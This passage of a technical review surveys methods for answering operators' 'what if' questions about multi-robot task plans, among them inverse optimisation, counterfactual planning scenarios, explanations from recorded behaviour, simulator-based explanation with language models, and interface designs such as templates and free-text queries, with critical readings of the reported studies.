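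*Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (Gupta, Genç and O'Sullivan, 2022) describes a program that finds which constraints to relax, and by how much, to make a requested change possible. It uses a list of weaker versions of each constraint that an engineer prepares in advance. The program starts with the weakest version of every constraint and tightens one at a time for as long as a solution exists. It keeps the user's request fixed, because otherwise it could resolve the conflict by dropping the request. If the listed deadlines are 10, 11, 12 and 15 minutes, and the tasks themselves are not negotiable, the program stops at 11 because no solution exists at 10.

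The order of the constraints affects the answer. In Gupta and colleagues' example, a buyer wants a Lenovo laptop with a 15-inch screen and ten hours of battery life, then adds a price limit of $2,000. The program recommends accepting 2.2 hours of battery life. The shop also has a 14-inch Lenovo with 4.5 hours for $1,899, but the program fixed the screen size before it processed the battery requirement. If the battery had come first, the program would have found the other laptop. The order effectively ranks what the user least wants to give up, so the operator should be able to set it in a robot team's interface.

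### What would have to be different?

An 11-minute deadline is one answer to the reverse query, "What would have to be different for B to do task 1?" B could also do task 1 if A did task 2 in 5 minutes instead of 6, or task 3 in 4 minutes instead of 5, because A's work would then take 10 minutes.

The operator might also ask what would make the planner choose this plan unprompted. If we ignore the deadline, A would have to finish tasks 2 and 3 in less than the 9 minutes the original plan takes, which means doing task 2 in under 4 minutes. The plan in which B does task 1 would then be the single best plan. A faster task 3 would not achieve this, because A also does task 3 in the original plan, so both plans would get shorter.

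If A needs exactly 4 minutes for task 2, the new plan ties with the original. Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, call a counterfactual explanation weak if at least one of the best solutions after the change has the desired property, and strong if all of them do. If times are in whole minutes, a change to 4 minutes is a weak explanation and a change to 3 is a strong one. An operator who makes the weak change may still get the old plan, because the planner can break the tie either way.

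The general method for finding such changes is inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation takes the costs as given and looks for the best plan. Inverse optimisation takes a plan as given and looks for the smallest change in the costs that would make it the best. If c stands for the original costs, d for the changed ones and x* for the wanted plan, the problem is to

minimise ‖d − c‖ such that f(d, x*) ≤ f(d, x) for every valid plan x,

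where ‖d − c‖ adds up the sizes of all the changes and f is the total cost of a plan. Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Optimization-Based Decisions in the Context of the GDPR*, proposed this use of inverse optimisation, and Korikov and Beck (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Inverse Constraint Programming*, extended it to questions about several decisions at once.

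Their procedure has two steps, which are easiest to follow if the two-robot planner minimises total working time instead of the makespan. The best plan is the same as before, with A on tasks 1 and 3 and B on task 2, for a total of 14 minutes. The first step adds the operator's request and plans again. B now does tasks 1 and 2 and A does task 3, for a total of 17 minutes. The second step looks for the smallest change that makes this new plan the best. The program proposes a change that makes the new plan at least as good as every other plan found so far. Here, it cuts B's time for task 1 from 7 minutes to 4. It then runs the planner with the new time. If the planner found a better plan, the program would include that plan in the comparison and propose another change. The planner finds none, so the answer is that B would need to do task 1 in 4 minutes.

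Korikov and Beck prove that the two steps find the smallest change if the objective is a weighted sum and only the weights on the decisions in the question may change. A makespan is not a weighted sum, so the procedure can miss an answer when the makespan is the objective. In that case, the first step picks the 11-minute plan, in which A does tasks 2 and 3. That plan still takes 11 minutes however fast B becomes, so the second step finds nothing. Yet an answer exists, because the 8-minute plan becomes the best once B needs only 3 minutes for task 1.

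Even where the procedure applies, the change it looks for may not exist. Korikov and Beck tested it on scheduling jobs on a single machine, asking how the jobs' priorities would have to change for some jobs to start at particular times. With ten jobs, no set of priorities worked for 8 of 20 questions about four jobs, or for 16 of 20 questions about eight. The requested schedules were all feasible, but in these cases no priorities would have made them the best. The method cannot change constraints such as deadlines, and Korikov and Beck suggest that allowing this might leave fewer questions unanswered.

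### Changing the planning problem itself

Engelhardt and colleagues do let constraints change, and they prove that this puts the problem one level above ordinary integer optimisation in the standard ranking of computational difficulty, even if only one constraint may change. The problem is harder because a program has to solve the whole optimisation problem again to check each proposed change.

In their experiments, the program had 10 hours for each of 960 small problems about choosing among 10 to 40 items, and it could change figures by up to 5%. It found the smallest change for 668 problems, reported that no permitted change would work for 250, and ran out of time on the other 42. The results were more encouraging for 44 routing problems with 45 to 262 points, where the program had to make the best route avoid a particular point by changing the figures in one constraint by at most 10%.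 It found an answer for 22 of them, taking 15 seconds on average and at most 63. An operator could wait that long before a mission, and perhaps during one, but half of the questions got no answer.

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) applies the idea to planners that work out a sequence of actions. It defines a planning problem as P = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A the actions, I the initial state and G the goal. The user states the property they want the plan to have as a logical formula ψ, which can use terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A separate rule specifies which single edits to the problem are allowed. An existential counterfactual scenario is a problem, reached with the fewest possible edits, that has at least one valid plan satisfying ψ. A universal one must have a valid plan,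 and all its valid plans must satisfy ψ.

In their example, a truck at a depot has to deliver meat to a butcher and coffee to a coffee shop. The driver is at the coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot, so no plan can complete the deliveries. An existential scenario puts the driver at the depot from the start. If the user then wants every plan to return the truck to the depot after the deliveries, a universal scenario adds "the truck is at the depot" to the goal.

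Gigante and colleagues allow edits to the initial state, the goal or the conditions for taking an action. Pairing each kind of edit with each of two kinds of scenario gives six problems. They prove that five are PSPACE-complete, the same class of difficulty as finding a plan. For the sixth, which pairs universal scenarios with edited action conditions, they prove only an upper limit on difficulty, and that limit is above PSPACE.

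The paper presents these results as a sign that the approach is practical. But PSPACE limits how much memory a program needs and only loosely limits how long it runs. The procedure for initial states tries the alternatives one after another, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of facts. The paper contains no experiments, so nobody knows yet how long an operator would wait. It also leaves out durations and other numbers, so the method cannot move a deadline or compare makespans.

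### Changes an operator can carry out

The smallest change is not always a sensible one. In whole minutes, the smallest change that makes B the planner's only choice for task 1 is to have A do task 2 three minutes faster. Making A three minutes slower at task 1 is an equally small change. The original plan would then take 12 minutes, so the planner would choose the 11-minute plan. This correctly answers the reverse query but would make the mission longer. Engelhardt and colleagues saw something similar in one of their examples, where the smallest change that brought an item into the solution was to make the items already chosen less attractive.

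Each of these methods can exclude such answers if somebody specifies in advance what may change and by how much. Korikov and Beck describe a client who asks why two deliveries are not coming sooner. The client can pay to raise the priority of those two orders but has no say over other customers' orders, so only the two priorities may change. For a robot team, the allowed changes might include extending the deadline by up to five minutes and calling in a spare robot, which would be in the model from the start but marked as unavailable. Road lengths would stay fixed, because an operator can't shorten a road.

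The list should also give each change a weight. Gigante and colleagues count edited facts, so making a spare robot available has the same weight as declaring a blocked road open. Engelhardt and colleagues do not fix the measure of distance, so an operator could give a minute's delay a low weight and a spare robot a high one.

Some figures cannot change independently of each other. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) show this in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, using a pendulum that a neural network keeps upright. If an explanation suggested moving the tip sideways without changing its height, the pendulum would usually need to be a different length. They prevent such suggestions by adding the fixed length as a constraint, or by describing the position with a single angle. Likewise, if robot A can only do task 2 faster by driving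 faster, its other tasks speed up too. Assuming that all its times shrink in proportion, a 10% increase in speed would bring the 11-minute plan within the 10-minute deadline. No increase would make it the best plan, though, because the original plan would also get shorter.

Fixed figures can still be wrong, so the operator needs a way to ask about them. In another of Gigante and colleagues' examples, the truck has to visit the coffee shop before the butcher, but the model has no road in that direction. The suggested change lets the truck drive there anyway. This suggestion is useless if the road doesn't exist, but it reveals an error in the model if somebody forgot to enter the road.

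## What if the robots have no central plan?

A program that answers what-if queries by planning again needs a planning model of the whole team, to which it can add the operator's constraint. Some robot teams have no such model. Each robot may follow a learned policy (a rule that chooses its next action from what it observes), or the robots may divide the tasks among themselves.

Developers usually produce learned policies by reinforcement learning. The robots try actions, receive rewards when they complete tasks, and gradually shift towards the actions that earn more. The resulting neural network may lead the ambulance to set up the camp before every rescue, but it contains no rule requiring this and no list of assignments that an operator could edit.

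Developers could build the operator's request into the rewards and train the robots again, but retraining takes far too long to answer a question. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) trained their policies for up to 400 million steps. Retraining might also change behavior the operator didn't ask about, so the new policies would be a poor guide to what the current team would do.

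### Robots that settle tasks among themselves

Robots can divide the work by exchanging messages, as the vehicles in the experimental system OPS-USERS do when they bid for tasks. In such a team, each robot may know only the costs and constraints that involve its own choices. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) describe CEDAR, a method in which the robot that receives a question collects the missing costs from the others.

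In one example, three agents each choose 0 or 1, and every pair of choices has a cost. Agent 1 has chosen 1, which costs 1 with agent 2's choice and 1 with agent 3's, a total of 2. The user asks why it did not choose 0. Choosing 0 would cost 2 with agent 2 and 3 with agent 3, a total of 5. CEDAR can shorten this explanation by leaving out agent 2, because the cost of 3 with agent 3 already exceeds the original total. In a survey of 127 people, 64% found an explanation with two reasons easier to understand than one with three, and 81% found it easier than one with four.

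CEDAR keeps every choice fixed except the ones the question asks about. For the two robots and three tasks, it would evaluate the 12-minute plan, in which only task 1 moves, and miss the 11-minute plan. It also assumes that no messages are lost, which is optimistic for robots in the field.

Rachmut and colleagues guarantee an explanation in favour of the original solution only if the question concerns at most k choices and the solution is k-optimal, meaning that no change to k or fewer choices would improve it. They tested 1-optimal solutions to meeting-scheduling problems with ten agents, asking each time about the best alternative for three to nine choices. In 14% to 22% of cases, CEDAR found no valid explanation, which by their definition means that the user's alternative was better than the original solution. CEDAR still worked with 50 agents, but the existing solvers could not find optimal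 solutions for 20 or more, so operators of large teams should expect some questions to have no valid explanation.

Operators may also have different questions when the robots have no central planner. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, gave 26 experts a scenario in which a swarm of drones searching for hurricane survivors suddenly stops or overlooks casualties. The experts asked about agreement among the robots 18 times (for example, how many had detected a casualty) and about scheduling only 8 times. Most of the experts were researchers, so working operators might ask about other things.

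### Answers from recorded behaviour

When nobody can inspect the rules that the robots follow, a program can still record what they do. Boggess and colleagues' 2026 method turns each recorded run into a diagram of completed tasks. Suppose the emergency team had learned policies, and three of its robots finished these tasks in one run:

| Robot | Tasks in the order it finished them |
|---|---|
| Ambulance | Camp, bomb, rescue |
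| Fire truck | First small pile, bomb, second small pile |
| Dump truck | Large debris |

The program goes through the robots one at a time. It creates a node for each task, labels it with the robots that did the task, and draws an arrow from each task a robot did to the next task that robot did. The ambulance and the fire truck defused the bomb together, so their sequences meet at one node. Finally, the program deletes every arrow that a longer path makes redundant. The result is a Hasse diagram, a standard way of drawing a partial order.

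In this diagram, the first small pile comes before the rescue because both connect to the bomb, even though no robot did both. It is unknown whether the large debris came before or after the other tasks, because the robots share no clock and the dump truck never worked with the others. Boggess and colleagues prove that no path through such a diagram contradicts the order in which any robot did its tasks, and that each robot's full sequence appears on some path.

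The program uses diagrams from many runs to answer three kinds of question. To answer "When do the ambulance and the fire truck defuse the bomb?", it describes each point in the runs with yes-or-no facts, such as whether the camp is up. It then looks for a minimal logical rule that separates the points where these two robots defused the bomb from all other points. It includes tasks with no known order as possibilities, so the answer might be that the camp and the first pile must be finished, and that the large debris may need to be.

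To answer "Why don't they defuse the bomb when only the camp is up?", the program compares those conditions with the successful cases and reports what is missing. To answer "What do the robots do after defusing the bomb?", it lists the tasks that directly follow as certain and the unordered ones as possible.

The word "must" in these answers can be misleading. Defusing the bomb takes only a robotic arm, so the fire truck could do it before the camp is up, but the robots never did so in the recorded runs. An operator who mistakes this pattern for a requirement could reject a good override. The diagrams also contain no durations, so they cannot show how many minutes a change would add.

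Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four simulated grid worlds, with up to nine robots and up to 19 tasks. It processed 100 runs and answered questions in under a second. For nine robots with seven search-and-rescue tasks, a diagram of one run had 8 nodes on average. The comparison method, which draws a separate graph for each robot, needed 534 nodes, but those covered all 100 runs. All 100 runs produced different diagrams, so the researchers' interface, which shows the three most frequent diagrams, would cover only three of the runs.

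Answers can also become too vague to use. In the warehouse test, with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones.

The method helped people in two small studies. In one, 20 participants answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with a summary based on the diagrams, against 3.1 with the separate graphs. In the other, 21 participants predicted the behaviour of search-and-rescue robots better for all three kinds of question, and rated the explanations higher on all seven scales. The differences were very large, but the comparison explanations listed only conditions that were certain. An example question in the appendix to *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* asks whether a robot would succeed and includes "maybe" as a possible answer, which people have little reason to choose if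 their explanation never mentions uncertainty.

### Checking an order that the operator proposes

An operator with a what-if query wants to propose something, and an earlier method from the same group allows this. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let the user name some tasks, the robots that should do them and the order, and leave everything else open. The program writes the proposal as

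P>0 [◇(τ₁ ∧ ◇(τ₂ ∧ …))],

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the proposed steps, ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "eventually". The formula is true if there is any chance, however small, that the first step happens and the second follows later.

The program checks the formula against a map of recorded behaviour, whose points show which robots have completed which tasks. If some path fits, the answer is yes. If none does, the program searches further, because the recordings may have missed something. It restarts the robots' policy from the recorded situations that got furthest through the proposed order and adds the new behaviour to the map. In the experiments, it did this ten times, for up to 50 steps each. If the order still does not appear, the program explains every step that failed, for example that one robot needs another's help to rescue the victim.

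Orders that the robots could produce took 0.8 to 24.4 seconds to check. Impossible ones took 2.2 to 126.8 seconds, with the longest check involving nine robots and five tasks. In a study, 88 people used explanations to judge whether another plan would work. They got 3.1 of 4 questions right with these explanations, against 0.6 with the comparison method. That method explained only the first failure in a plan, and Boggess and colleagues acknowledge that their sample question cannot be answered without knowing the second. The result is a good reason to list every failure, but much of the gap comes from the choice of questions.

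A yes is more reliable than a no. According to a proof in the paper, a yes is always correct, though it may describe something the robots would do only once in a thousand runs. A no means only that a limited search did not find the order. Even a correct no applies only to the present policy, and the robots might be able to carry out the order if an operator steered them. The method also assumes one joint policy based on the state of every robot, so it does not suit teams whose robots each sense only their own surroundings.

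### Rerunning a simulator with one thing changed

A simulator can force a robot to do something it would never do on its own, and show how the others react. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, by Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), describes a system called AXIS in which a language model selects which simulations to run. AXIS deals with driving, where each vehicle has its own goal, so the results apply only partly to robots that share their tasks.

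The user asks why a vehicle did something. The language model can then give the simulator four commands: add a vehicle, remove one, change how one behaves from a chosen moment onward, or look up what one was doing at a given time. After each simulation, a program turns the result into text, and the language model drafts an explanation and chooses the next command. It can stop once it has enough information, and must stop after ten rounds.

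In one scenario, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn right, and the second car changes lanes to the left. To explain the lane change, the language model reran the simulation without the first car and concluded that the second had been reacting to it. It then put the first car back and made the second stay in its lane, which reduced safety and efficiency. A third vehicle was irrelevant. Without the simulator, a language model attributed the lane change to the first car moving ahead and "creating space", which is nearly the opposite of what had happened.

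Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Instead of human judges, another language model, Claude 3.5, compared each explanation with an expert's and rated its correctness from 1 to 5. Ratings rose by 0.23 to 0.64 points for all five models. The paper reports an improvement of 7.67% to 17.83%, but the ratings in its table give roughly 7% to 21%.

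The judge also used the explanations to predict where a vehicle was heading and what it would do next:

| Prediction | No explanation | Language model alone | With AXIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle's goal | 56% correct | 45% to 59% | 50% to 73% |
| Vehicle's next action | 53% correct | 27% to 59% | 45% to 73% |

Goal predictions improved for four models and stayed the same for the fifth. Predictions of the next action improved for two and got worse for three. Most of these figures are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the smaller differences mean little.

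The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage. AXIS is scored on its best explanation from any round, chosen using the judge's ratings, while the language model alone had no rounds to choose from. An operator could not choose this way, because it requires already knowing the expert's answer.

AXIS did badly when other vehicles behaved irrationally or were hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everybody follows the traffic rules, so they never tried simulations in which somebody broke them. All five models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may propose better tests. Gyevnár and colleagues also say it is unclear how AXIS would work with many more agents, as in a warehouse.

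An earlier version of this approach has some support from a study with people. The method in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and Lucas, 2023) also finds causes by simulating altered driving scenes, but without a language model to choose the scenes. Participants rated its explanations as highly as good ones written by other people, and the explanations increased their trust in autonomous vehicles.

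An operator who asks "What if the ambulance defused the bomb?" has already chosen what to change, so a program could simulate that change directly. Developers of a robot team can also load the robots' actual policies into the simulator, whereas people who simulate traffic have to guess how other road users would react. If the change puts a robot in a situation it never met in training, the simulated robot should react as oddly as the real one would, provided the simulated sensor readings are realistic.

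### Reading the communication network

Some robots with learned policies pass messages to each other through a graph neural network, in which the robots are nodes and the communication channels are links. In a graph attention network, a common type, each robot gives every incoming message a weight, and its weights add up to 1. A fire truck might give 0.7 to the ambulance's message, 0.2 to its own observations and 0.1 to the dump truck's message. These weights suggest that the ambulance is influencing the fire truck most.

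Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination*, tested three programs that look for the most influential links. Attention Explainer reports the weights. GraphMask looks for the smallest set of links that keeps the network's output nearly the same, and either includes a link fully or leaves it out. GNN-Explainer looks for the links that carry the most information about the output, and can include a link partially.

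To measure the quality of an explanation, Kailas and colleagues rerun the network with some links removed. If F(G) is the output with all links, S the links in the explanation and G∖S the rest, they calculate

necessity = |F(G) − F(G∖S)|, and sufficiency error = |F(G) − F(S)|.

If an explanation is good, removing the links it marks as important changes what the robots do, so the first value is high. Keeping only those links nearly reproduces the robots' original behavior, so the second value is low. Subtracting the second value from the first gives a single score.

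The tests covered three simulated tasks: reaching assigned goals without seeing the other robots, passing through a narrow gap, and finding a landmark. Each used teams of three, four and five robots, with 50 runs per setting. GNN-Explainer scored best and GraphMask worst, probably because influence is often too spread out for a simple in-or-out choice.

Kailas and colleagues then changed the training so that robots would concentrate on fewer messages. They added a penalty, λ × H(α), where α stands for the weights, λ sets the penalty's strength, and H is the entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal. The entropy is 1.10 for three equal weights and 0.80 for the fire truck's weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With this penalty, Attention Explainer became the best of the three methods on every task, although it only reads out the weights.

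They report little or no loss of performance, but some of their figures are less reassuring. With four robots, the average time to find the landmark rose from 95 to 135 steps, though the times varied greatly. In the narrow gap, the share of four-robot runs without a collision between robots fell from 58% to 32%, while the success rate rose from 69% to 100%. A developer would need to check the effect on the actual mission before using the penalty.

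These programs show which messages affect the robots' actions at a given moment, but not what would happen later in the mission if a robot did something else. They could still help an operator choose what to simulate, although the study involved no users. If the fire truck hardly responds to the dump truck, for example, it is more promising to simulate a change in the ambulance's behaviour than in the dump truck's.

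### What each method guarantees

| Method | What an operator can learn | What is guaranteed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEDAR | The cost of a different choice | Exact costs, if the agents' figures are right and all of them reply | Nobody else adjusts |
| Task diagrams | The order of tasks and who worked together | Agreement with the recorded runs | Untried changes are missing |
| Checking a proposed order | Whether the present policy can produce it | A yes is correct | A no may come from too little searching |
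| AXIS | Why an agent acted, and what a change would lead to | Nothing beyond the accuracy of the simulator | The language model may overlook a cause |
| Graph explainers | Which messages matter now | Nothing in advance, but the quality is measurable | No outcomes |

Recordings can miss even things the robots do on their own. If the robots do something in one run out of a hundred, there is a 37% chance that 100 recorded runs will not include it. And if an operator forces the ambulance to go to the bomb first, the team may end up in a situation that would never occur in ordinary runs.

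A simulator can cover robots that have no central plan, but it has to model the other robots well. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) show how much this can matter, using a simulated patient treated by a clinician and an AI assistant together. If the clinician had overruled the assistant at one step, the failed treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to what the clinician and the assistant would have done differently afterwards, and 54.4% to the change in the patient's condition. A simulator that replayed the original later decisions could therefore get the result badly wrong.

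Records of a finished mission may not show what would have happened if a robot had acted differently. Suppose a robot fails to open half of all doors, whichever of its two grippers it uses, and today a door stayed shut. If the failures come from jammed doors, the other gripper would have failed too. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently by chance, the other gripper would have had an even chance of opening the door. Both explanations fit the same records. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that observations alone cannot settle such questions, and they add assumptions about how chance works to get an answer. An operator planning tomorrow's mission can avoid the problem by asking how often each gripper will work, which can be estimated from the records.

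## How do operators ask, and how are answers shown?

All these methods start from a change the operator has already named and end with a result that the interface must display. The design of the interface therefore affects which changes operators can propose and how much of the answer they take in.

### What people want to know

Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, studied what questions arise about planners that route many robots or game characters without collisions. They interviewed four specialists for about an hour each: two in warehouse automation, one in mining, construction and transport, and one in computer games. They then wrote three simple programs that explain routes, and used a questionnaire to show ten experts, mostly academics, sample explanations and a draft list of questions. They stopped recruiting when the answers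 no longer produced new kinds of question.

The final list has 23 questions in five classes:

| What the question is about | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 13 | Why did this robot wait here for so long? |
| The measure of quality | 3 | Why is this plan not optimal? |
| Patterns over many plans | 3 | Why is there always congestion in this area? |
| The algorithm | 3 | Why does the planner take so long on this map? |
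| The design of the system | 1 | Why do I need this many robots? |

All 23 questions begin with "why" only because Brandao and colleagues define an explanation as the answer to a why-question and reworded the other questions to fit. One participant asked how to change the layout to reduce congestion, which is a reverse query. They turned it into a question about the cause of the congestion, with a change to the map as one possible answer. The list is therefore poor evidence of how often people want to ask "what if".

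*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives a second list, with the questions in their original forms. The researchers collected them from the future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. The list includes "What happens if we enforce this?", "Can this be done?" and "How can this be done?" alongside the why-questions.

Planning again can answer many questions of both kinds. For instance, an operator can find out whether a warehouse needs all its robots by removing one and seeing how the makespan changes. Questions about recurring congestion are harder to answer because it takes many plans to reveal a pattern.

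Participants in Brandao and colleagues' study also described what a useful explanation would need. Real planners for large teams are rarely optimal, so an odd route often results from a shortcut in the planning algorithm. Congestion often starts with a single event, such as one robot blocking a path, and the explanation should name that event. One participant objected that a sample explanation was "all about agent 4" and left out the effects on the other robots. Managers and engineers need different levels of detail. With hundreds of robots, even experts may not know what a good solution looks like, which leaves them without a foil (an alternative plan to ask about).

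In this study, the people most like a robot team's operator are engineers on the warehouse floor, who may have to keep robots out of an area during maintenance. The study covers them only through participants' descriptions of likely users, and Brandao and colleagues suggest studying them directly.

### Ticking boxes, editing a copy and choosing a template

Ticking a box is the easiest way to propose a change. Haid, Tran and Fottner (2025), in *Explainability in AI-Based Scheduling*, built a what-if page for factory shift plans. Employees tick the times they are available and move sliders to show which jobs they prefer. The page then recalculates the schedule and shows two scenarios side by side, or reports that no schedule is possible.

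For the emergency team, a grid of seven tasks and four robots would have 28 boxes, and the operator could propose a new allocation by ticking boxes, without typing. The operator could not use the grid to make a request such as "not before noon" or "avoid the bridge" unless the designer had included that option. It is better to leave the boxes active for robots that lack the right equipment, and explain the problem when somebody ticks one. Greying them out would stop the operator from asking a question that could reveal a wrong entry in the planning model.

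Operators can propose changes more precisely by editing a copy of the plan, where they drag a task to another robot or a different time. An editor for the whole schedule, unlike the one in CE-MRS, would let them specify a complete foil, but they would have to make every change it requires. For example, an operator who sends the ambulance to the bomb first would also have to move the camp and both rescues.

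Haid and colleagues use this difficulty to teach people why scheduling needs a computer. In a small game, players drag employees into a shift plan under time pressure, and rules turn red when a player breaks them. Afterwards, players can compare their plan with one that the solver found in milliseconds. During a mission, a copy of the plan used for trying out changes must also look unmistakably different from the live plan, or an operator may redirect a moving truck by accident.

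Templates are sentences with gaps, such as "Why does [robot] do [task] instead of [robot]?" The operator picks a sentence and fills the gaps from lists. Lera-Leri and colleagues wrote ten templates for degree plans, and each one translates into constraints that enforce something absent from the plan, veto something in it, or do both. For the bomb, the template above would give

x′(ambulance, bomb) = 1 and x′(fire truck, bomb) = 0.

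The veto matters because robots in the emergency team may share a task, so without it the planner could meet the request by sending both vehicles. An operator who types "What if the ambulance defused the bomb?" probably doesn't consider that possibility, but the designer of a template can decide in advance whether to allow it.

A template can also encode the wrong meaning of a question. When a student asks why a whole group of subjects is in one semester, Lera-Leri and colleagues' constraint only requires the solver to move at least one of them. An operator who asks why the ambulance has three tasks in a row may want to know what happens if it has none of them, so the list of templates should offer both "not all" and "none". Each added template makes the right one harder to find.

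### A dialogue about part of a plan

Operators often have a partial plan in mind, with more than a single reassignment but less than a complete schedule. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues) describes a program that accepts a partial plan as a set of actions and their order, then either explains why it cannot work or suggests a revised plan.

In one example, a fire chief in Tempe, Arizona, has to put out a small fire. The program's plan sends small fire engines and has the chief address the media. The chief also expected big engines and a social media post, so the chief enters all four actions as a foil, the alternative plan to compare with the program's. The chief can choose the actions from a drop-down list or speak them, but speech works only with full action names and a fixed sentence pattern. The program displays a transcript of the spoken foil and waits for the chief to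 confirm it before using it.

No valid plan contains all four actions. In the planning model, small and big engines cannot both go out, and once the post is online the chief can no longer address the media separately, since the media will pick up the news from the post. The chief knows neither rule. The program compares the planning model with a model of what the chief believes, and looks for the smallest set of corrections to those beliefs that would rule out the foil. One correction is enough, so the program reports only the rule about the media. The chief still doesn't know the rule about the engines, and may well propose sending both kinds again.

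The chief can then ask for a new plan in three ways. The first is the closest plan, which keeps as many actions from the foil as possible. In the example, it keeps the small engines and the media address, the same two actions that the chief found insufficient. The program cannot do better without information about which actions matter most to the chief, because any valid plan must drop one action from each pair.

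With the second method, the program shows each set of conflicting actions and the chief decides what to give up. With the third, it shows every largest combination of actions that would work, and the chief picks one. In this example, the chief would resolve two conflicts with the second method or compare four combinations with the third. If a foil contained five separate pairs of conflicting actions, the chief would face five decisions or 32 combinations, so resolving conflicts seems better for long foils.

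On the researchers' computer, the explanation took 51 seconds, and each of the last two methods took about 30. That is acceptable before a mission but slow during one. The explanation also depends on a guess about what the chief believes, although the program can start by assuming that the chief knows nothing. The program treats every disagreement as a gap in the chief's knowledge, so if the planning model were wrong about the engines, the program would present that error to the chief as fact.

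Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether people ask about their own alternative. They had 35 students choose a plan for a delivery problem and then showed them a different one. Of the 32 who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the program had not suggested their plan, and 20 asked why it had chosen its own plan over all others. Most preferred the general question even though they had just picked a plan they could have asked about, so an interface should probably offer both kinds of question.

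The students who asked about their own plan received one missing fact about the problem and could then ask for a second. The others received both facts at once. Of those who got the facts one at a time, 83% found the final plan acceptable, compared with 42% of those who got them together. This could mean that people absorb information better in small portions, but the 83% figure comes from at most 12 people, and they had chosen their own question.

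### From free text to a constraint

Operators who type questions in ordinary language can ask for anything, but the system then has to turn each question into a constraint. Language models made this practical. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with OptiGuide, a system Microsoft used to plan the delivery of servers to its data centres.

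Suppose a planner at a coffee company asks, "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?" OptiGuide gives a language model the question, along with examples of earlier questions and the code that answered them. The model writes a line of code that sets the amount shipped on that route to zero. A separate check makes sure the code runs, and sends it back for repair if it doesn't. The solver then plans again with the new constraint, and the language model turns the solver's output into a short answer that compares the new cost with the old one. The language model never does the planning, so the numbers are as reliable as the solver, provided the code expresses what the planner meant.

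GPT-4 reached 93% accuracy with ten examples of the same kind of question, up to 84% with ten examples of other kinds, and 59% with none. The standard was strict because the researchers sorted the questions into sets, usually of 10 to 30, and counted a set as correct only if every answer in it was right. But they generated the questions from patterns and had GPT reword them, and real operators' questions are likely to be less tidy.

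Free text can also cover requests that need no new plan. Microsoft's planners often wanted to check whether a resource was available, find out how stock had varied over the past month, or see a chart of delays. An operator who wants to know how much battery a drone has left would not want to search a list of what-if templates.

In robotics, researchers have mainly used language models to turn instructions into plans. In *FLEET* (2025), a language model converts an instruction into a graph of tasks and rates how well each robot suits each task, and a solver computes the schedule. The system ran on two four-legged Spot robots. *Automatic MILP Model Construction for Multi-Robot Task Allocation and Scheduling* (2025) uses one language model to write the optimisation model and another to turn it into code. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) refines its prompts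 in feedback loops until the resulting robot commands are consistent.

A what-if query should be easier to translate than a whole mission, because the planning model already exists. As *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) points out, answering such a question takes only a small change to the original model's code. But the best accuracy figures come from other fields, so developers of a robot team would have to measure accuracy themselves.

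Fouilhé and colleagues compared free-text questions with templates. They gave 131 members of the public 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The family had 19 goals, such as shopping and a sports match, each worth some points, but not enough time for all of them. About half of the participants chose questions from templates. The others typed questions to a system based on the language model GPT-4.1-mini, or clicked on questions it suggested.

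The two groups made about equally good plans, averaging 20.8 points out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with templates. The language-model group asked about half as many questions, 11 on average against 23, but one question such as "Can I add any other goal?" could check many goals at once. This group also rated the explanations as more helpful. However, 62% of its questions were suggestions that participants clicked, which the researchers had added because people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions. Free text therefore did little to improve the plans here, and much of its appeal may have come from the suggested questions, which a template interface could offer too.

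When the researchers checked 100 questions by hand, the system had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors were fairly harmless, such as an unnecessary request for clarification. But the system only had to recognise the type of question and match it to goals it already knew. The researchers had switched off the part that turns a new wish into a formal goal, so that everyone would solve the same problem. The system would need that part to handle an instruction such as "keep the trucks off the bridge until the camp is up".

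### Making a misunderstanding visible

Both accuracy figures come from older language models, so newer ones probably make fewer mistakes in the code. But better models cannot remove ambiguity from the question. In an example from Li and colleagues, a planner asks whether a delivery can arrive "fifteen days earlier", which could mean fifteen days before today, the planned date or the deadline.

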